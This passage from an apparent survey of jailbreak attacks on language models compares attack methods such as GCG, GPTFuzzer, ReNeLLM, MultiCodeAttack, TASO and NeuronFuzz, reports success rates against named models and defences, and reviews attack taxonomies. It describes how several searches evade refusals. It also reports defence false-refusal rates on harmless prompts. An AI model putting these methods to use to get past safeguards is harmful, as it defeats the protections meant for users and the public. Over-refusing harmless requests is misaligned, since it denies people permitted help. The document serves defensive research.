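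TERM monitors how widely the attention in one layer is spread. For attention weights pᵢ over n tokens, it computes the normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1 if every token gets an equal share. With four tokens and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.68. TERM averages H over recent positions and compares it with the average while the model was reading the prompt. If attention becomes more spread out and stays that way, a control signal C rises from 0 towards 1.

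The layer normally adds an update to each token's representation. TERM multiplies the updates at recent positions by

ω = 1 − βC

where β sets the strength of the intervention and ω can't go below −1. If β were 2, a signal of 0.1 would shrink the update to 0.8 of its size. A signal of 0.75 would make ω equal to −0.5, so the layer would subtract half the update instead of adding all of it.

Without this reversal, TERM blocked only 41.7% of attacks on Llama 3.1, compared with 97.0% for the full method and 38.1% for the undefended model. When Dang and colleagues removed the comparison with the prompt, the model wrongly refused 77.8% of harmless requests that touched on sensitive subjects.

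The table gives results before and after adding TERM. Attack success is again 100 minus the percentage of attacks blocked. Harmless refusals are the average refusal rate on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of safe requests that can look unsafe.

| Model | GCG success | ReNeLLM success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 → 0 | 63 → 3 | 5.6 → 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 → 0 | 97 → 2 | 5.0 → 0.6 |
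| Gemma 2 9B | 10 → 8 | 73 → 11 | 13.7 → 6.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 → 2 | 90 → 86 | 4.7 → 4.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 → 6 | 76 → 79 | 2.9 → 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 → 0 | 31 → 28 | 7.8 → 7.7 |

On the three main models, TERM stopped nearly all the ReNeLLM attacks and also reduced false refusals, which few defences manage. It hardly affected ReNeLLM on the newer Qwen models in the table, and on Qwen3 14B both attacks did slightly better with the defence in place. TERM doesn't seem to work reliably across models.

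Dang and colleagues tested the defended and undefended models with the same prompts. An attacker with access to the weights could include TERM in the model before running GCG, but the researchers leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

### Classifying the output

A classifier that checks the reply has an advantage over one that checks only the prompt, because even if the request is disguised, an answer useful to the attacker usually states the harmful content in readable form. Output classification should therefore hinder all three kinds of attack, unless the attack also disguises the answer.

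Luo and Han's results mostly fit this. ReNeLLM succeeded on 91% of requests with undefended Vicuna and 39% when Llama Guard 3 checked the conversation. Adding WildGuard reduced this to 11%, and adding a third classifier, GuardReasoner, reduced it to 4%, so the classifiers evidently missed different replies. SequentialBreak was harder to catch. Its success rate fell from 100% to 97% with Llama Guard 3 and to 53% with all three classifiers, perhaps because its replies surround the harmful part with harmless material.

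The researchers then combined defences at different points and tested the combinations on two newer models with 200 HarmBench requests. The most secure combination used two filters on the prompt, a self-reminder and the three classifiers on the conversation. It reduced the success of five attacks by an average of 100% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also refused 7.6% and 8.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, respectively, while neither model refused any without these defences.

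Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, used together to check only the prompt, reduced attack success by 90.4% on one model and 84.8% on the other, and refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts on each. This pair adds about 7 billion parameters, compared with 43 billion for the larger combination. A provider with many ordinary users might reasonably prefer the pair, although several times as many attacks would succeed as with the larger combination.

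Luo and Han chose attacks because they succeeded on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may have missed attacks aimed at a particular defence. The reductions in attack success apply to existing methods, one of which, ReNeLLM, could keep trying new prompts.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM on nine closed models. The table gives the ASR in per cent for five of them, with two other attacks for comparison. The cipher attack is CipherChat, and Morpheus is the researchers' own agent, which adapts its questions over several turns.

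| Attack | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 28 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| ReNeLLM | 38 | 36 | 15 | 42 | 37 |
| Cipher | 61 | 45 | 5 | 25 | 44 |
| Morpheus | 51 | 88 | 40 | 57 | 80 |

GPT-5 was less resistant than the older GPT-4.1 to GPTFuzzer and the cipher attack. Resistance varied at least as much between developers as between model generations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant to all four attacks. Morpheus was the most successful attack on every model except GPT-5, so many of the models that resisted a single prompt were jailbroken during a conversation.

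The strongest models of 2026 appear much more resistant to published attacks. Luo and Han found success rates near zero in pilot runs on the best proprietary models, and left those models out of the main study partly for that reason. They also note that a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after repeated violations, which makes such tests hard to reproduce. The pilot results are consistent with the very low success rates for static obfuscation on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but not with CodeChameleon's roughly 70% on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The pilot runs didn't include CodeChameleon's prompt, so a fixed attack can apparently still work on a strong model if its developer hasn't defended against that form.

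A low success rate may mean only that an old prompt has stopped working. Luo and Han tried three well-known role-play templates on GPT-4o, and all scored 0%, below the 7% for plain requests. GPTFuzzer, which mutates such templates, reached 34%, and TurboFuzzLLM had reached 98%. OpenAI had evidently made GPT-4o resistant to the familiar templates but not to searches for new ones.

More queries can also overcome apparent resistance. TurboFuzzLLM jailbroke GPT-4-0613 on 80% of HarmBench's requests with 4,000 queries and on all of them with about 8,000. Transferred GCG suffixes had a 14% success rate against the same model.

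The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4 is mixed. GPTFuzzer searched for new templates against it and succeeded on only 1% of requests, though 80 queries per request is a small budget for that method. CodeAttack's three fixed versions reached 24%, compared with 90% for CodeMimicry's adaptive attack. The two code attacks were tested with different requests and judges, but the gap again suggests that the model had learned to refuse particular code prompts more than harmful requests in code generally.

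GCG is harder to assess in this way, because a failed transfer to a closed model shows only that the available suffixes don't work. On open models, GCG can be run directly, and Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 4% on Llama 3.1 and 3% on Qwen 2.5, close to Tan and colleagues' result for a smaller search on gpt-oss-20b. These results suggest that the standard search has become less effective, not just its old suffixes. Stronger searches are still possible, since PRS succeeded on 55% of JailbreakRadar's questions with Llama 3.1, compared with 48% for GCG.

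## Attacks that fit two groups, and other classifications

ReNeLLM can count as a mutation attack on one try and a code attack on the next, even for the same request. It rewrites the request and then randomly picks one of three tasks, so about a third of its prompts are code-completion tasks and the rest use a table or a passage of text. Other researchers also classify it differently. Dang and colleagues treat nested scenarios as a separate family, with ReNeLLM as the example. *AutoJailbreak* (2024) divides attacks into static and dynamic, and lists ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon as static and GPTFuzzer as dynamic, although ReNeLLM writes a new prompt after every failure.

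### Newer attacks that combine groups

Most code attacks use a fixed template in a single programming language. *MultiCodeAttack* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) searches for a better one, starting with templates in 14 languages, nine common and five less common. It picks a language with an upper-confidence-bound rule like the one Yu and colleagues tested for choosing seeds in GPTFuzzer. It then has the target model rewrite a template in that language, inserts the request and scores the reply. Templates that score well go into a pool for further rewriting.

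MultiCodeAttack's search is close to GPTFuzzer's loop, with code in place of stories. Its prompts fit the code group and its search fits the mutation group. Strictly, it belongs only to the code group, because mutation-based optimisation was defined as rewriting natural-language prompts, but that definition would put two nearly identical searches in different groups.

How much the search contributes depends on the model. On requests for malicious software, turning off the mutation step lowered the ASR from 80.8% to 40.7% on Llama-2-13B, but only from 95.6% to 92.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. Without mutation, the attack could still switch languages and try again, so the second result doesn't show that one fixed code prompt would do as well. On AdvBench, MultiCodeAttack averaged 93.4% over eight models, while the best version of CodeAttack averaged 43.0% but had only one attempt per request.

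MultiCodeAttack is also hard to classify by the access it needs to the target model. The target model judges whether its own reply was harmful, and the attack's score depends on that judgement and its confidence, which the program calculates from token probabilities. If a service doesn't reveal these probabilities, another model judges the reply instead. The attack is therefore grey-box against some targets and black-box against others.

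*TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adds a suffix to a readable template that contains the request, then alternates between improving the suffix and improving the template. The suffix step uses GCG on open models and random search on closed ones. If the prompt fails, an attacker model summarises what was wrong with the replies and revises the template's instructions accordingly.

Wang and colleagues justify the combination by splitting the probability of success according to how the reply begins:

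P(success) = P(agrees) × P(success | agrees) + P(refuses) × P(success | refuses)

The second product is usually small, because a reply that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help. A suffix mainly raises P(agrees), and a template mainly raises P(success | agrees), though Wang and colleagues argue that a template can raise both. As an invented example, if the two factors start at 0.2 and 0.4, their product is 0.08. A suffix that raises the first to 0.8 gives 0.32, and a template that raises the second to 0.9 gives 0.18. Using both gives 0.72. *Don't Say No* tried to repair the same weakness in GCG's loss by changing the loss, whereas TASO keeps the loss and changes the text around the suffix.

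PRS had already combined a suffix with a template, but its search left the template unchanged. TASO fits both the mutation group and the suffix group, because each describes only half of what it does. Wang and colleagues describe TASO's access to closed models as black-box, although the attacker receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Under the three levels that Hong and colleagues use, this access is grey-box.

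*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a plain mutation attack can need a model's weights. A refusal gives GPTFuzzer no information about how close a template came to working. *NeuronFuzz* replaces the judge's verdict with a continuous score, calculated from the activity of selected neurons while the model reads the prompt, so the model doesn't have to write a reply for each candidate. Gradients of the score indicate which parts of the template to change, and a separate language model proposes fluent replacements. The request itself stays the same.

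The prompts are readable templates, as in GPTFuzzer, but the attack needs the same access to the model as GCG. Xu and colleagues also tested the finished templates on other models and report an average ASR of 69.6% on open-weight models and 44.1% on six proprietary ones. With the five best templates combined, the figures rose to 92.6% and 60.0%.

### Prompt form and search method

These cases are hard to classify because the group names describe different things. "Code-based encapsulation" describes what a prompt looks like, "mutation-based optimisation" describes how a program finds one, and "adversarial suffix optimisation" describes both. An attack that searches for a code prompt therefore fits two groups. None of the three covers a role-play prompt written by hand.

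The terms "mutation" and "optimisation" also overlap. GCG tries random token swaps from a shortlist and keeps the best, which is mutation followed by selection. GPTFuzzer chooses templates to maximise a reward, which is a kind of optimisation. The searches differ in the size of each change (a token or a whole passage), what proposes it (a gradient or a language model) and the signal used to decide whether to keep it.

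The grid below classifies attacks by the form of the prompt and, separately, by the signal that guides the search. AutoDAN here means the genetic algorithm. A dash means only that none of the attacks named here belongs in that cell.

| Form of the prompt | No search | Random tries | Replies | Token probabilities | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Handwritten role play | ReNeLLM (table or text task) | GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoDAN | NeuronFuzz |
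| Code task | CodeChameleon, CodeAttack | ReNeLLM (code task) | MultiCodeAttack (probabilities hidden) | MultiCodeAttack (probabilities visible) | – |
| Request and suffix | – | – | – | – | GCG |
| Template and suffix | – | – | – | PRS, TASO (closed models) | TASO (open models) |

Even this grid simplifies TASO, which also uses replies to revise its template. AutoDAN-Turbo and GPTFuzzer share a cell, although AutoDAN-Turbo saves strategies for later requests and GPTFuzzer saves whole templates. A third dimension could record what each attack saves, but the grid would then be harder to read than a list.

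The rows are useful for predicting which prompt filters and transformations will work. For example, GCG's suffix depends on exact tokens, while a code template mostly doesn't. Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing and retokenisation generally did little to weaken MultiCodeAttack. However, in their table for harmful text, the ten results with defences are identical to two decimal places for DeepSeek-Coder-7B and Qwen3-32B, so at least one of the two columns is probably a copying mistake.

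The columns describe what the search requires. This may differ from what the attacker can see of the final target, because GCG and NeuronFuzz can both run on a surrogate model.

### Four other classifications

Other researchers classify attacks differently, usually because they want to answer a different question. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, first divide attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In their scheme, white-box attacks use gradients, token scores or fine-tuning, while black-box attacks complete a template, rewrite the prompt or have a language model generate it.

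For JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues asked whether a method alters the question and, if so, how it produces the new prompt. This led to six categories:

- Human-based methods use jailbreaks that people have shared online.
- Obfuscation-based methods encode, translate or split up the question.
- Heuristic-based methods improve an existing jailbreak by mutation, random search or a genetic algorithm.
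- Feedback-based methods make targeted changes in response to gradients or scores.
- Fine-tuning-based methods train a model to write jailbreaks.
- Parameter-based methods leave the question alone and change how the target samples its reply.

Lv and colleagues sort attacks into human-designed prompts, optimisation and long-tail encoding, which uses formats that are rare in safety training. In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng classify 43 attacks twice, once by the weakness they exploit and once by what it takes to run them. The table shows how each scheme classifies three of the main methods.

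| Scheme | GCG | GPTFuzzer | CodeChameleon | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | White-box, gradient-based | Black-box, genetic rewriting | Black-box, code injection | What must the attacker be able to see? |
| Chu and colleagues | Feedback-based | Heuristic-based | Not tested, probably obfuscation-based | How does the method make its prompts, and from what starting material? |
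| Lv and colleagues | Optimisation-based | Not named, probably optimisation-based | Long-tail encoding | Does the attack rely on a person's ingenuity, a search or an unfamiliar format? |
| Zhou and colleagues, by weakness | Learned behaviour patterns, dependence on the reply's opening | Learned behaviour patterns, diluted attention | Unfamiliar input, diluted attention | What would a developer have to repair? |
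| Zhou and colleagues, by operation | Repeated attempts, unnatural text, open targets | Repeated attempts, natural text, open and closed targets | One attempt, natural text, open and closed targets | Could someone use it on a real service? |

The surveys disagree even about access, which seems the most objective basis for classifying attacks. Yi and colleagues put AutoDAN among black-box attacks, while Chu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues call it white-box. AutoDAN needs token probabilities but not gradients, so it fits neither category of a two-level scheme. PRS has the same problem. Yi and colleagues discuss it under gradient-based attacks, although it uses random search, and Chu and colleagues call it black-box, although it needs token probabilities.

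Classifying attacks by access also gives little information about what their prompts look like. Yi and colleagues define prompt rewriting as putting a prompt into another natural or non-natural language. This definition fits ciphers and translations, but they also include GPTFuzzer, whose templates are in ordinary English. They place ReNeLLM under scenario nesting, a form of template completion, although they describe it as using six rewriting functions.

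The JailbreakRadar scheme groups GCG with PAIR and TAP because all three work without a starting jailbreak and make changes in response to feedback, even though GCG produces random-looking tokens and the other two produce prose. GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN and PRS form another category because they start from human-written jailbreaks. This distinction helps explain Prompt Guard's uneven results in the defence tests.

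However, the scheme's definitions don't quite produce those categories. GPTFuzzer uses feedback to choose its templates, and AutoDAN minimises the same loss as GCG, so "heuristic" and "feedback" overlap. The first question, whether a method alters the request, separates only one of the 17 attacks from the rest, because Chu and colleagues count an added suffix as an alteration. The table on their project page, *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, has a separate column for starting jailbreaks, which explains the placement of GCG and GPTFuzzer better than the category names.

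Lv and colleagues divided attacks this way to show that handwritten prompts take effort and go out of date, and that encodings exploit a gap in safety training. But their division, like the three groups here, mixes criteria, since "human-designed" and "optimisation-based" describe how someone found the prompt and "encoding" describes its form. CodeChameleon could also count as human-designed, because people wrote its rules and template.

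### Classifying attacks by weakness

Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for describing how attacks work without explaining why they succeed. They distinguish four weaknesses that attacks exploit. Two come from training: inputs that are rare in the training data, and human-like behaviour that a model has learned, such as responding to persuasion. The other two arise while the model runs. Extra material can draw the model's attention away from the harmful part of a prompt, and a model tends to continue from whatever opening it has produced. One attack can have several labels. The three researchers labelled every attack independently, then settled their differences.

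If the labels are right, this scheme is the most useful one for a developer, because each weakness suggests a remedy. For example, a developer could address unfamiliar inputs with wider safety training, and dependence on the opening with checks during or after the reply. But researchers often don't know why an attack works, as with CodeChameleon, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the quantities in their formal definitions can't yet be measured.

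Zhou and colleagues don't label GCG as an attack on attention, but the experiments in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* suggest that it is one. A new experiment on how an attack works can therefore change its category.

Some of the operational labels are doubtful, though they should be easier to check. The survey labels CipherChat's prompts as unnatural text but CodeChameleon's as natural, even though CodeChameleon's contain code and a sentence with its words out of order. It also lists only open models as targets for GCG, although the method became famous because its suffixes transferred to closed models.

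Zhou and colleagues then looked for correlations between weaknesses and operational features across the 43 attacks. Attacks that search for learned behaviour patterns tended to need repeated attempts (r = 0.57), and white-box attacks on the reply's opening tended to use unnatural text (r = 0.57) and avoid closed targets (r = −0.53). These correlations remained significant after a correction for the 99 pairs tested. But they largely follow from the definitions, since a search usually requires repeated attempts and computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. Later attacks also copy earlier ones, as the researchers point out, so the 43 attacks amount to fewer than 43 independent observations.

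Hong and colleagues also let an attack have as many labels as apply. MultiCodeAttack could then count as both an encoding attack and a heuristic search, with no need to decide which matters more. But the categories then overlap, so comparing their average success rates counts some attacks twice. Such averages would be unreliable even if the categories were separate. When Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks, they found that leaving out a single method could reverse one category's advantage over another. A ranking of the three groups here would have even less support, because the five main methods include only one code attack and one suffix attack.

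### What the three groups leave out

The grid's largest omission is multi-turn attacks, in which earlier messages and replies are part of the jailbreak, so it has no place for Morpheus, the multi-turn agent by Chen and colleagues. All five methods in the grid produce a single message meant to work by itself, even if a program needed many attempts to find it. Hong and colleagues distinguish multi-turn attacks that spread a harmful purpose over individually harmless turns from those that gradually escalate. A filter that examines messages one at a time may have nothing to detect until late in the conversation.

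The groups also leave out prompts that people write by hand, such as role play, false claims of authority and emotional appeals. GPTFuzzer starts from such prompts, but it is classified only by what it does with them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues) fills this gap with a taxonomy of seven families: impersonation and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding, conflicting goals and data poisoning. They developed it partly from a challenge in which 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, and produced 1,364 conversations with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each.

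Some of those conversations were not jailbreaks in the sense used here, because their tasks involved provoking a false statement or extracting a hidden word. The taxonomy also has the opposite gap to the three groups, since Giarrusso and colleagues concentrate on prompts that people can read and write, and GCG's suffixes are not prompts of that kind. It can still describe the content of a GPTFuzzer template, for instance as role play combined with a claim of authority, while the word "mutation" does not describe that content.

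Some attacks don't change the prompt. For example, an attacker can fine-tune the model or adjust its sampling settings until it answers a plain request. These attacks don't fit a classification based on prompts, but Yi et al. and Chu et al. include them in their schemes.
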